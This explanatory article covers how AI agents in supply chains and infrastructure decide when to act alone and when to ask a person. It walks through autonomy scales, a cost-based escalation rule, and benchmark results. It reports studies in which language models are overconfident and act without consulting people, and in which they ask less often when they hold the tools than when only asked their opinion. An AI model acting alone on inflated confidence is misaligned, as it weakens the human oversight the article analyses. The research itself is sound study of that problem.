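# AI agents in supply chains, infrastructure and emergency alerting: when they act alone and when they ask a person

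## What these agents decide, and how far on their own

In this field, an agent is software that observes a situation, chooses an action and carries it out through other systems. Shops, hospitals, grid companies and emergency services use agents for three jobs: forecasting and filling shortages, allocating existing resources, and warning people. Most agents are semi-autonomous, meaning they make some decisions alone and need a person for others. Engineers have long asked which decisions need a person, and they are asking again because software can now read and write ordinary language.

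Fortune (2025), citing a company blog post, reported that Amazon uses an AI model to forecast demand across its supply chain. A person or another program still has to turn the forecast into a purchase order. Other systems allocate goods that a company already owns. In Mexico City, a system that Walmart (2025) calls Self-Healing Inventory looks for overstocks and reroutes the surplus to the stores that need it most. Walmart presents the system as part of its work on AI and automation but doesn't say what kind of model, if any, picks the destination. Software that sorts emergency calls also allocates resources, in this case ambulances and dispatchers' time.

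A warning can be an alarm or a public alert. An alarm goes from a system to its operator, the person who supervises it. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes a proposed AI agent for power grids that sends its operator an alarm in advance when its confidence in an action is low. A public alert, such as an earthquake warning sent to every phone in a region, goes to people outside the organisation and does not require an AI model.

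### A hospital group and its intravenous fluid

An invented example will help distinguish these ideas. A group of hospitals buys bags of intravenous fluid, the sterile solution that nurses drip into a patient's vein. An agent monitors the stock in each hospital, daily use, delivery dates and emails from suppliers. The operator is the group's supply manager.

The agent can do three things. It can reorder from a supplier. Ordering too much wastes money and storage space, but the manager can often cancel the order. It can move stock between hospitals, which helps one ward but leaves another with less. Or it can declare a shortage, after which doctors across the group start to ration fluid and postpone some operations. A needless or late declaration harms patients.

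Nothing obliges the manager to give the agent the same freedom in all three.

### Rules, optimisers and language models

Software ordered supplies long before language models existed. Under the usual method, called a base-stock rule, the software sets a target for each product, counts the stock on the shelf and on its way, and orders the difference. The target rises when demand is erratic or deliveries are slow. It also depends on the relative costs of running out and overstocking. If a shop loses a profit *p* on each sale it misses and pays *h* to hold each unsold unit for a period, the target depends on the ratio *p*/(*p* + *h*), which operations researchers call the critical fractile. With a profit of 9 and a holding cost of 1, the ratio is 0.9, and the shop should hold enough to meet demand about nine times in ten. Anyone can check such a rule afterwards, but it uses only the numbers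 in its formula and assumes that the future will look like the past.

An optimisation program searches for the plan that best meets stated goals within stated limits. For the hospital group, it might look for the cheapest set of transfers that leaves every hospital with at least two days of fluid. The quality of the plan depends on how well people describe the problem. If the description omits one hospital's burns unit, the plan will not account for it.

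A language model, by contrast, takes in text and produces text. *OM Forum—Supply Chain Management in the AI Era*, a vision statement with 42 contributors from research and industry, distinguishes the model from an agent, which is a larger system that may use the model to plan steps, call tools and act within set limits. Such an agent can read a supplier's email about a flooded factory, which a base-stock rule cannot. But the paper also warns that a language model may leave out a key constraint while sounding confident, and may give different answers to the same input. It therefore recommends using language models together with mathematical ones, and cites Microsoft's cloud supply chain, which does this for demand forecasting and fulfilment.

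Some experimental evidence supports combining a language model with an inventory rule. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) built 1,320 ordering problems from synthetic and real demand data, with sudden shifts and seasonal patterns in demand, and deliveries that arrived late or never. On a normalised score where higher is better, the rule alone reached 0.445 and the model alone (Gemini 3 Flash) reached 0.494. The score rose to 0.538 when the model saw the rule's recommendation and could override it. When the model instead estimated demand and the rule placed the order, the score was 0.501, hardly better than the model alone.

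The model and the rule helped in different ways. The model detected shifts in demand and lost orders, and used common knowledge such as when swimwear sells. The rule handled the arithmetic for long delivery times, where the model often failed to account for goods in transit. The model also sometimes treated random noise as a real change in demand. The experiment covered only single-product problems, so it didn't test sharing scarce goods between several places.

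### Degrees of autonomy

Whatever sits inside the agent, its designers must still settle how far it can go without a person. Five degrees cover most arrangements.

| Degree | What happens | In the hospital group |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | The agent recommends and a person acts | The manager reads a suggested order and places it |
| Approval gate | The agent prepares an action, which waits for a person's approval | A transfer is ready but no van leaves until the manager agrees |
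| Veto window | The action goes ahead unless a person stops it in time | An order goes out at five o'clock unless the manager cancels it |
| Action reported afterwards | The agent acts and then informs a person | The manager finds the day's transfers in an evening report |
| Action alone | The agent acts and nobody hears of it unless they look | Routine top-ups appear only in a log |

The approval gate and the veto window look similar on a screen, but they lead to opposite results when the manager doesn't respond. If the manager is asleep, the agent will still act once a veto window expires, but it won't act at an approval gate.

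Lists of this kind go back to Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978). They studied how people could remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, because engineers could not yet build a machine to do such work unaided. Their ten-level scale offered some of the benefits of full autonomy through partial autonomy, in which a person would hand over tasks, watch, and step in.

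A single scale, however, doesn't show which parts of a task are automated. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four functions that can each be automated to a different degree: taking in information, analysing it, deciding, and carrying out the decision. The hospital agent might count stock and forecast use by itself, offer the manager three possible transfers, and book the van automatically once she has picked one. Sensing, analysis and execution are then highly automated, while the decision stays with her. This is a good reason to distrust the word "autonomous" in a company's announcement, since it often leaves unclear which of the four functions the company has automated. The paper also notes that automation changes people's work and doesn't just reduce it. For example, a manager who used to count bags now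 has to judge whether the agent's count is right.

Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objected to the ladder because it makes every gain in automation look like a loss of human control. He proposed treating automation and human control as separate dimensions, and argued that designers should seek high levels of both. In the hospital group, for example, an agent could place hundreds of orders a day by itself while the manager sets the spending limit, sees every order and can halt them all at once. The objection seems right, but it leaves open whether a person with those controls will use them well.

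More recent scales for AI agents are based on the user's role. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, name five levels: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. (Their "operator" directs the work at every step, a narrower sense than the control-room one.) They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to work without its user, and they treat it as a choice separate from capability. A very capable agent may have to ask before each step, while a program that only does arithmetic may run unsupervised. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses these levels to classify companies' agents by risk. At its approver level, the agent contacts the user only in specified risk scenarios, so it acts alone in some cases and asks for approval in others. This mixture is probably normal in supply chains, and it makes more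 sense to assign a degree of autonomy to each kind of action than to the agent as a whole.

Baek and colleagues tested a few of these arrangements in a classroom game where 69 participants managed stock for three products. Participants who read the combined system's recommendation and reasoning, then made the final order themselves, scored 0.534 on average. The same system scored 0.482 with no person involved, and 0.464 when it placed the orders and participants could only offer guidance every four periods. Human judgement therefore helped when participants decided each order, but occasional guidance did not. Few supply managers have only one product to think about at a time, as these participants did.

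### Warnings inward and outward

Escalation means handing a decision to a person instead of acting on it. That person is an operator whose job is to answer the agent and who can look things up, correct it or refuse. An agent can also escalate to a stronger model, as in *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), where a junior language model passes work to a senior one. An agent's escalation threshold is how sure it must be to act without asking. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) derives this threshold from the burden of asking and the harm of a mistake.

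A public alert goes to people outside the organisation, who did not agree to supervise the agent and mostly cannot check what it tells them. They can act on the alert or ignore it, and a correction ten minutes later will not reach everyone who has already left home. An unnecessary alert may send a whole town onto the roads, while an unnecessary escalation takes up some of one person's time. An escalation can also lead to a public alert, as when an agent detects a probable gas leak and asks its operator whether to alert the public. In the hospital case, the declaration of a shortage is not a public alert because it stays within the organisation, but many people will still act on it without being able to check it.

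Any warning, inward or outward, has one of four outcomes.

| | The shortage happens | The shortage does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent warns** | Correct warning | False alarm |
| **The agent does not warn** | Miss | Correct silence |

Making a given system's trigger more sensitive reduces misses but increases false alarms. *OM Forum—Supply Chain Management in the AI Era* gives the example of medical diagnosis, where AI may lead doctors to overlook fewer cases but call back more healthy people. Better data or a better model can reduce both kinds of error, but the choice of where to set the trigger remains.

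That choice is easier if the agent is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If the hospital agent puts the chance of a shortage at 70 per cent on a hundred occasions, a shortage should follow on about seventy of them. Calibration alone is not enough, because a system that reports the long-run average every morning may be perfectly calibrated but will never identify the weeks when a shortage is more likely.

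The table is hard to fill in from real records. Suppose the agent warns of a shortage, the manager buys more fluid, and no shortage comes. The record then shows a false alarm, even though the warning may have prevented the shortage. Medicine has a related problem, which *OM Forum—Supply Chain Management in the AI Era* calls verification bias. Doctors often learn whether a system was right about a tumour only if somebody orders a biopsy, so mistakes in cases that nobody follows up go unnoticed.

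### What is in use in late 2026

Some large companies let software act alone on routine stock decisions, and language models advise people in several more. It is much less clear how often language-model agents order or move goods without a person's approval, because the strongest claims come from people with something to sell or from writers who cite no source.

PYMNTS, a trade publication, opens an article with a ship that detects a threat in the Red Sea, reroutes itself around Africa and renegotiates its deliveries without a human in the loop. The article names no ship or owner. The law firm Foley & Lardner writes on Mondaq that Walmart uses agentic AI to replenish stock autonomously, and that the agents of Flexport, a freight forwarder, manage about 40 per cent of its forwarding operations by themselves. The firm gives no source for either statement, so the Flexport figure should count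 as a claim until the company confirms it.

Walmart's own account is narrower. In 2025 the company wrote that Self-Healing Inventory redirects stock automatically, and it claimed savings of more than $55 million without explaining how it calculated the figure. But it listed its "Agentic AI Tools" separately. Those tools answer employees' questions about missing items and recommend next steps, which counts as advice only on the scale above. On a later page, Walmart describes agents that help anticipate demand and decide where to keep inventory, but it gives no figures and doesn't say which actions need approval. In June 2026 Retail Brew quoted Walmart's John Furner on agentic operations: "it's early, and there's a lot that we have to learn."

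The evidence from infrastructure is better, and the systems decide less on their own. Leyli-abadi and colleagues, some of whom work for grid and railway companies, describe GridOptions as the first AI-based decision-support tool in the control room of a transmission operator, a company that runs a high-voltage network. It sets out evidence for and against a range of options, and the engineer chooses. They find much the same in rail and air traffic, where German Railways has an automatic dispatching assistant, researchers test learning agents in simulators, and human controllers still have final responsibility for air safety.

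Even people who sell the software say most supply chains are at an early stage. In *How using autonomous AI in supply chains can build economic resilience*, Gieger and Metzger (2026) write that people still have to interpret the software's predictions and act on them across disconnected systems. Metzger heads industry AI at SAP, which sells software to automate that work. They also cite a forecast by the research firm Gartner that spending on supply chain software with agentic features will grow from less than $2 billion in 2025 to $53 billion by 2030. Spending figures don't show how many decisions the agents make or whether any companies have stopped requiring human approval.

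People with a commercial interest also make the case for keeping agents as advisers. In TechRadar's *AI agents shouldn’t run your supply chain*, a director at Wiliot, which sells sensors for tracking goods, argues that agents lack physical data and context. For example, a jump in stock may reflect a promotion that most of the company has not yet heard about. He recommends more sensing, which Wiliot sells. His point about context holds regardless of the product, and it agrees with the view in *OM Forum—Supply Chain Management in the AI Era*, a source with less commercial interest, that automated forecasting, ordering and routing work well in steady conditions and falter during unexpected disruptions.

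## Acting or asking: the cost comparison behind escalation

An agent that never asks a person will repeat its mistakes at scale, but asking about everything saves nobody any work. In *Act or Escalate?*, Matthew DosSantos DiSorbo of Harvard Business School and Harang Ju of Johns Hopkins University derive a simple rule for when an agent should act alone and when it should ask.

Call the cost of asking *c_l* (the *l* is for labour), the cost of a wrong action *c_w*, and the agent's probability of being right *p*. (In the base-stock rule, *p* was a profit.) If the agent asks, the organisation pays *c_l* for certain. If the agent acts, the organisation pays nothing when the action is right and *c_w* when it is wrong, so acting costs (1 − *p*) × *c_w* on average. Asking is cheaper when *c_l* is smaller than that average, which rearranges to:

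ask when *p* < 1 − *c_l*/*c_w*

The right-hand side is the escalation threshold, and it depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If a mistake costs twice as much as a question, the agent should ask whenever it is less than 50 per cent sure it is right. At ten times the cost the threshold is 90 per cent, and at a hundred times it is 99 per cent.

In the hospital group, suppose a question takes up $50 of the supply manager's time and the agent has a 90 per cent chance of being right about an order. If a wrong small order wastes $200, the threshold for acting is 1 − 50/200, or 0.75. The agent should place the order, because acting costs $20 on average and asking costs $50. If a wrong large order wastes $1,000, the threshold rises to 0.95. With the same 90 per cent chance of being right, acting would cost $100 on average, so the agent should ask. If the group sets one confidence level for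 all orders, the manager will get too many questions about small ones or too few about large ones.

Someone has to estimate each cost. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), which applies the same comparison to content moderation, calculates the cost of human review as the time it takes multiplied by the reviewer's hourly pay. This is a fair start, but a badly phrased question takes more than one reply, which adds to the reviewer's time. In *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) answered 227 questions from AI models with just "yes, go ahead". Models that had simply asked for permission nearly always went on to act, but those that had offered alternatives or asked about timing often did not, because "yes" didn't answer the question.

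### When the agent misjudges its own chances

The rule depends on the true *p*, but an agent has only an estimate. The second theorem in *Act or Escalate?* covers estimates that are always off by the same amount. An agent that overstates *p* by 0.1 behaves as though its threshold were 0.1 lower, so it sometimes acts when it should have asked, while one that understates *p* by 0.1 sometimes asks when it could have handled the case itself. Either bias raises the average cost, and a bigger bias raises it further, because the agent chooses wrongly in more cases and the true *p* in the worst of them is further from the threshold.

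For the large order, an agent that is right 90 per cent of the time but reports 98 per cent confidence will clear the 0.95 threshold and place the order, at an average cost of $100, when asking would have cost $50. For the small order, an equally accurate agent that reports 70 per cent confidence will spend $50 on a question to avoid an average loss of $20.

When mistakes are expensive, failing to ask can waste far more money than asking needlessly. A needless question about a large order wastes at most the $50 it costs, but an agent that places a large order certain to be wrong loses $950 more than if it had asked.

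In practice, an agent's errors of confidence also vary from case to case. *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, by the independent researcher Nadeem Shaikh, shows that if such an agent uses the correct threshold, its extra cost per decision is at most the cost of an error multiplied by the average gap between its stated and true probabilities. An agent whose confidence is off by 0.05 on average will waste at most $50 per large order. Shaikh concludes that better calibration is worth more than a cleverer decision rule.

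### When the person is slow or mistaken

In the model that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju use, the person answers at once and is right by definition, since the correct answer is whatever the person prefers. A real supply manager may be in a meeting, and she may choose badly. The following extension, which is this text's own and not theirs, allows for both. Let *h* be the chance that the person decides wrongly and *c_d* the expected loss from waiting for an answer. Asking then costs *c_l* + *c_d* + *h* × *c_w*, while acting still costs (1 − *p*) × *c_w*, so the rule becomes:

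ask when 1 − *p* > *h* + (*c_l* + *c_d*)/*c_w*

Suppose the agent is 90 per cent sure that it should move fluid from one hospital to another. A wrong transfer would cost $100,000 in postponed operations and emergency purchases, so acting alone would cost $10,000 on average. The manager gets such decisions wrong 4 per cent of the time. If the delay in waiting for her costs $5,000, asking would cost $9,050 on average ($50 for her time, $5,000 for the delay and $4,000 for her possible mistakes), so the agent should ask. If the delay costs $7,000, asking would cost $11,050, so the agent should act alone.

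The agent should ask a manager only if waiting would cost less than $5,950. If each hour of delay costs the receiving hospital $1,000, the agent should ask a manager who answers in five hours but not one who takes seven.

If the manager is wrong as often as the agent, asking her gains nothing, even if her answer is free and instant. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, moves her error rate closer to the agent's. If she approves whatever the agent proposes, her error rate is the same as the agent's, and each question still costs $50.

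*h* should come from the cases that the agent actually escalates, which are likely to be harder than average. In Shaikh's test of two programming models, for example, the stronger model failed 19 per cent of all tasks but 44 per cent of those that the weaker model had failed. A manager's overall record may likewise overstate how well she handles the questions she receives from the agent.

Both versions of the rule assume that the costs are known and fixed, which DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju list as a limitation. Both assign the same cost to every error, though ordering slightly too much is a different mistake from ordering the wrong product. They minimise the average cost, so they suit an organisation that can absorb an occasional bad result. They also treat the cost of an interruption as constant, when in practice the same person has other questions to deal with.

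Applying the rule to one decision at a time can also mislead. Suppose the agent reads a supplier's email as cancelling a delivery and prepares forty small orders to replace it. Each order clears the 0.75 threshold. But if the agent has misread the email, all forty orders are wrong and the group loses $8,000, when one $50 question would have settled the matter. The agent should apply the rule to its reading of the email rather than to each order, which raises the threshold for acting without asking to above 0.99.

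### How language models make the choice

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models on decisions that people had already made. The models had to predict whether a hotel guest would keep a booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher. A fifth dataset, of moral dilemmas about a self-driving car, served as a secondary check. The models were a smaller and a larger one from each of the Qwen, GPT-5, Llama and Mistral families.

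Most cases came with a hint about accuracy, for example that lenders had approved 91 per cent of applicants with a credit score above 700. The model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or hand the case to a person. The researchers varied the accuracy in the hint to see how high it had to be before each model acted alone. They sampled 250 cases for each condition.

They then calculated an implicit threshold for each model, the accuracy at which it would ask half the time. For GPT-5-mini this was about 53 per cent, which would be right if a mistake were about twice as bad as asking a question. For the smaller GPT-5-nano it was 91 per cent, which would be right if a mistake were about eleven times as bad. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B it was above 100 per cent, meaning that, according to the researchers' fitted line, both would hand over most decisions even if they were certain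 to be right.

Model size did not predict the threshold, as the larger model asked more often in the Qwen family but less often in the GPT-5 family. None of these thresholds is wrong in itself, because the researchers had not yet told the models the costs of acting or asking. But a company that switches models could unintentionally send its staff far more or far fewer questions.

Next, the researchers removed the hint and used each model's rate of asking to infer its estimate of its own accuracy. Models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. The method is indirect and works best if a model asks steadily less as accuracy rises, which several did not do. On average, GPT-5-mini appeared to rate its own accuracy at 80 per cent and scored 78 per cent, but it underrated itself by 38 points in one loan condition and overrated itself by 27 in one condition with Wikipedia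 comments.

The researchers then told two of the models that a wrong action cost four times as much as asking, which sets the correct threshold at 75 per cent. They also varied how much the models reasoned before choosing. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model chose the lower-cost option.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Costs not stated, little or no reasoning | 62.0 | 64.7 |
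| Costs stated | 63.9 | 75.8 |
| More reasoning | 61.9 | 73.2 |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8 | 87.1 |

Qwen improved only when it was given both the costs and more room to reason about them. GPT-5-mini improved with either one alone and improved most with both. The runs with more reasoning used 50 cases per condition instead of 250, so their results are less certain.

Training worked even better. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of how to take the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and compare the result with the cost of asking. The model then chose correctly almost every time, including on the film dataset, which the training had left out.

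This near-perfect score depended on the hint. Without it, the model made up an accuracy, usually between 75 and 85 per cent, and used that in the same arithmetic. Its score fell to about 84 per cent, and even that overstates its ability. When a mistake is only twice as bad as asking a question, or fifty times as bad, any figure between 75 and 85 per cent leads to the same choice, so a guess does no harm. When a mistake is four times as bad, the exact figure matters, and the model was right only 48 to 68 per cent of the time. It had learned to do the arithmetic, which ordinary software can do, but not to estimate *p*.

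Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, let models answer or decline exam questions. A right answer earned one point, declining earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost between 0.1 and 100 points. With a penalty of 3 points, a model should answer only if it is more than 75 per cent confident, the same threshold that applies to an agent when a mistake would do four times as much harm as stopping to ask a person. As the penalty rose, the models still answered almost everything, and telling them to use their own confidence to decide made hardly any difference. The researchers then used a formula to decide for the models, comparing their stated confidence with the threshold. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, this raised the average score of all ten models at penalties of 10 or more.

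All of those scores were still below zero, the score a model would have earned by declining every question. The formula could not make up for bad confidence estimates. Gemini 3 Flash's stated confidence, for example, averaged 89 per cent and differed from its actual accuracy by about 50 points.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) models the chance that a language model declines a question as a function of its confidence and the question's difficulty, and argues that confidence does drive the choice. This can be true alongside the results above, although they seem to conflict, because a model may decline more often when it is less sure and still fail to move its threshold when the cost of mistakes rises. GPT-5-mini was in both cost experiments but responded to costs only in the one by DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, perhaps because the hint there included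 its accuracy.

### Tests on newer models

Both cost experiments used models that are small or older than the best models of late 2026. No published test seems to have applied the cost threshold itself to the newest models, but several have examined whether those models ask when they should and whether their confidence is accurate.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), from Scale AI, gave coding agents tasks with missing or contradictory information that emerged only during the work. The best models available that spring did well with complete instructions, but when they had to decide whether to ask, none achieved more than a fraction of that performance. Some never detected that anything was missing, and others detected a problem but still got the answer wrong. Training improved both a mid-sized model's questions and its results.

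Pochampally tested ten models from 2025 and 2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on 156 short scenarios about everyday tasks such as deleting files and making purchases. Some scenarios came in pairs meant to differ only in how serious a mistake would be. These pairs are the closest thing to a test of whether newer models respond to *c_w*. Raising the stakes reduced how often models acted by between 0 and 65 percentage points, depending on the model. A later review found that many pairs also differed in other ways. On the pairs where only the stakes changed, raising them made Opus 4.8 act 100 percentage points less often and GPT-5.6 Sol 12 points less often. These numbers are rough because there were so few scenarios, but models appear to differ widely in how much they respond to stakes.

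The same study gives a reason to doubt any threshold that researchers measure by asking a model for its opinion. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to consult the user 47.5 per cent of the time when shown a proposed action, but 4.2 per cent of the time when given the same task and the tools to carry it out. All ten models asked less when they had to do the work themselves, though the two set-ups differed in several respects, so the cause is unclear. Rewording the question also changed how often a model chose to act, by between 4 and 52.5 percentage points. The thresholds in *Act or Escalate?* come from predictions in a chat, where choosing to act had no effect, so a hospital agent with access to the ordering system might ask less often than it would in a chat.

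The newest models differ greatly in how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked six of them 41 questions, three times each, about an invented archive of financial documents. When GPT-5.6 Sol received only the relevant documents, it stated 98.5 per cent confidence on average, and never less than 90 per cent, but only 83 per cent of its 123 answers were right. When Claude Fable 5 stated at least 90 per cent confidence, it averaged 94.5 per cent and was right 95 per cent of the time. Its accuracy on such answers fell to 89 per cent when irrelevant documents surrounded the evidence, while its confidence hardly changed.

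If the same gap held for hospital orders, an agent built on GPT-5.6 Sol would place every large order without asking a person. Acting alone would cost about $170 per order on average, while asking would cost $50. The real gap is probably smaller, because the automatic grader rejected some correct answers that were written in a different form.

A larger comparison, *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. It used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Someone who guessed among the four options and always claimed 25 per cent confidence would score about 0.19. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access. Five models did worse than the guesser. The worst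 was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the more recent models, so newer models are not always better calibrated. Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question, so an agent built on it might ask a person too often.

Exam questions differ greatly from supply orders, but research on agents has also found overconfidence. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) compares three ways of getting an agent to state its confidence, and in all three the stated confidence exceeded the agent's success rate. One suggested reason is that a model tends to justify an action it has just chosen. The confidence figures were still useful for ranking tasks from safest to riskiest.

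The agent's confidence figures therefore need correcting before anyone uses them in the rule. The hospital group could do this from its own records. If orders that the agent called 98 per cent certain turn out right 82 per cent of the time, the software should treat 98 as 82. But correction has limited value if the model reports 98 per cent for every order. With every order corrected to 82 per cent, the rule would send all large orders to the manager and no small ones, and the group could have set that as a fixed rule without using the model.

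Training can make an agent's stated confidence more informative. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes rewarding a small agent for how well its stated confidence matched the outcome. In two text-based simulated worlds, the agent became better at predicting early which tasks it would fail, without lowering its success rate. Results in a simulated online shop, the setting closest to purchasing, were inconclusive.

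### Handing over to a stronger model

In *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, the small model can hand over to the larger one partway through an answer, which Shaikh calls Bayesian self-escalation. As the small model writes, software records the model's uncertainty about each next word. The software has learned from earlier tasks with known results how this uncertainty differs between successes and failures. It uses each new reading to update the estimated chance of success by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. If the estimate falls below a threshold, the larger model takes over.

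At the last step, the threshold is *q* − *γ*/*L*, where *q* is the larger model's chance of being right, *γ* is the cost of handing over and *L* is the cost of a wrong answer. This is the extended rule above with the larger model replacing the manager, *q* replacing 1 − *h*, and *γ* replacing *c_l* + *c_d*.

Earlier in the task, the agent can also wait for more evidence. In Shaikh's simulation, the best threshold stayed below 0.1 until the final step, where it jumped to 0.75. Under a cruder rule, which only compared handing over now with finishing alone, 62 per cent of tasks were handed over at the first word. If the hospital agent expects a supplier's reply within the hour, it may do better to wait than to interrupt the manager now.

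Shaikh also tried the idea on two real models, with 257 small programming tasks. The small model solved 62 per cent of them alone and the large one 81 per cent. Together they solved 75 per cent, with 37 per cent of the tasks going to the large model, and generated about as many words as the small model did alone. The word count understates the computing used, because each word from the large model takes more.

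The main weakness is errors made with confidence. In the simulation, Shaikh made a growing share of the small model's failures look like successes. When that share reached 30 per cent, overall accuracy had fallen from 95.2 to 85.7 per cent. The small model also handed over less often, 37 per cent of the time instead of 47, although it needed more help. Moving the threshold does not solve this, because these failures produce the same signals as successes. A manager therefore can't tell whether an agent is doing better just because it asks fewer questions.

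Shaikh suggests checking whether other models agree with the answer. This helps only if different models make different mistakes. Sánchez found that the six models he tested tended to fail on the same questions, though the strength of this tendency depended on how the answers were graded.

### Decisions too rare to estimate

One objection is that, for rare disasters, the formula gives an exact answer based on numbers that nobody has. Suppose the hospital group declares a shortage about twice a year. Being 95 per cent confident that an agent gets fewer than one in a thousand of these decisions wrong would require about 3,000 in a row without an error, which would take 1,500 years. The cost of a wrong declaration is also hard to estimate, since it might postpone a few operations or lead to a death. If *c_w* rises from $100,000 to $10 million, the threshold rises from 0.9995 to 0.999995, and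 no record could show whether the agent meets either one.

The group can avoid the need for exact numbers by setting a fixed rule that the agent never declares a shortage without the manager's approval, however confident it is. Rough limits are enough for the cost comparison to support this rule. If the agent is never justified in being more than 99 per cent confident and a mistake costs at least $100,000, acting alone costs at least $1,000 on average, while asking a manager who is available and rarely wrong costs $50. The same reasoning supports requiring approval for actions that nobody can undo.

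Models also seem to follow a written rule more reliably than they weigh costs. Pochampally gave three of the ten models explicit policies on when to ask, which they applied correctly 97 to 100 per cent of the time. All the errors were unnecessary questions. The cases were artificial and the three models did not include the most capable ones, but ordinary software can enforce such a rule whether or not the model would follow it.

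The argument for always asking a person is weaker in a fast emergency, when waiting may do as much harm as a mistake and that harm may be as hard to estimate. Someone must then decide in advance what the agent should do if nobody answers, which requires the same guesses about how likely and how severe each harm would be. A fixed rule lets people make those guesses before the emergency, when they have time to argue about them.

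The rule must also sort cases by something that software can check, such as the product or the value of an order. An instruction to "ask about anything serious" leaves the model to judge what is serious. But a fixed rule wastes money when it covers too much. There are hundreds of routine reorders, and the group soon learns whether each one was right, so it can estimate *p* and *c_w* from its records. A rule that sent them all to the manager would cost $50 per reorder to prevent an average loss of $20.

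## How many questions and alarms a person can handle

The cost comparison treats each question as if it were the only one the person had to answer. Operators at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, had too many alarms to handle on 24 July 1994, the day of an explosion and fires there. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a case summary from Britain's workplace-safety regulator, lists the excessive alarms among the failings because they made the operators' emergency response less effective. The alarms came from ordinary process controls, not from an AI model.

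The alarms were one of several problems. A control valve was shut while the control system showed it as open, the screens gave no overview of the process, and staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. Operators in that position need to find the few alarms that explain the fault, and a long list makes that harder.

### Alarm floods

EEMUA, an association of industrial companies, first published its guide to alarm systems, EEMUA 191, in 1999. According to Operations Engineer's *EEMUA releases guidance on industrial alarm systems* (2024), the main standards for process plants, ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682, are consistent with the guide, and rail and nuclear trainers have also used it.

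A paper from the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) takes its definitions from ISA-18.2 and the EEMUA guide. An alarm signals a problem that requires the operator to act. An alarm flood is a period in which alarms arrive faster than the operator can manage, for example more than ten in ten minutes. The flood ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. This lower threshold keeps a plant that hovers around ten from entering and leaving the flood state every few minutes.

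In an example of typical targets from Emerson, which sells control systems, each operator receives fewer than 288 alarms a day, or one every five minutes, and the system is in flood less than 1 per cent of the time. Both limits are needed because a daily average can hide a flood. An operator who gets 200 alarms in one hour and three an hour for the rest of the day receives 269, which meets the daily target, but the system has been in flood for about 4 per cent of the day, probably when the operator was most needed.

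The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016) notes that following EEMUA 191 may mean cutting alarms by an order of magnitude, and that companies struggle to do this while keeping operators aware of what the plant is doing. The definition of an alarm is a useful first filter. If the hospital agent reports moving ten bags of fluid and the manager doesn't need to act, the message belongs in the evening report.

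### How a queue changes the answer

Filtering doesn't help when every question is worth asking. For the fluid transfers in the previous section, acting alone costs an average of $10,000 per transfer, while asking costs $4,050 plus $1,000 for each hour of delay, so the agent should ask if the manager will answer within 5.95 hours.

Suppose a supplier fails and the agent prepares forty such transfers in one morning, each of which would take the manager 15 minutes to check. Each transfer easily passes the test on its own, but checking all forty would take her ten hours. Only the first 23 answers would arrive soon enough to justify the wait.

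| What the agent does | Average total cost |
|---|---|
| Acts alone on all forty | $400,000 |
| Asks about all forty | $367,000 |
| Asks about 23 and acts alone on 17 | about $332,000 |

The agent's confidence is the same for all forty transfers, so no escalation threshold based on confidence alone can separate the 23 from the 17. The agent also needs the length of the queue. This calculation is generous, since it assumes the manager works for almost six hours without a break and checks the last transfer as carefully as the first.

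### A budget for interruptions

An attention budget limits how often an agent can interrupt its operator in a given period. In *Learning to run a power network with trust*, Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021) made such a budget part of a competition with 100 participants. Each entrant built an agent to run a simulated high-voltage network through 24 week-long scenarios divided into five-minute steps.

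In the simulation, a power line that carried too much current for too long, for example 15 minutes, disconnected automatically. Its power then flowed through other lines and could overload those as well. If this left any customers without electricity, the scenario ended in failure. To make the task harder, a simulated opponent disconnected a line about once a day, for between two and eight hours. The agent could respond cheaply by switching lines on or off or changing connections inside substations, or more expensively by changing how much power the generators produced.

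When the agent had little confidence in its own actions, it could also send an alarm naming one of three areas of the network. Each alarm used one unit of the attention budget. The budget held at most three units and recovered by 1.5 units a day while the agent stayed silent. An agent with a full budget could therefore send three alarms in a row, but then had to wait about 16 hours to send another.

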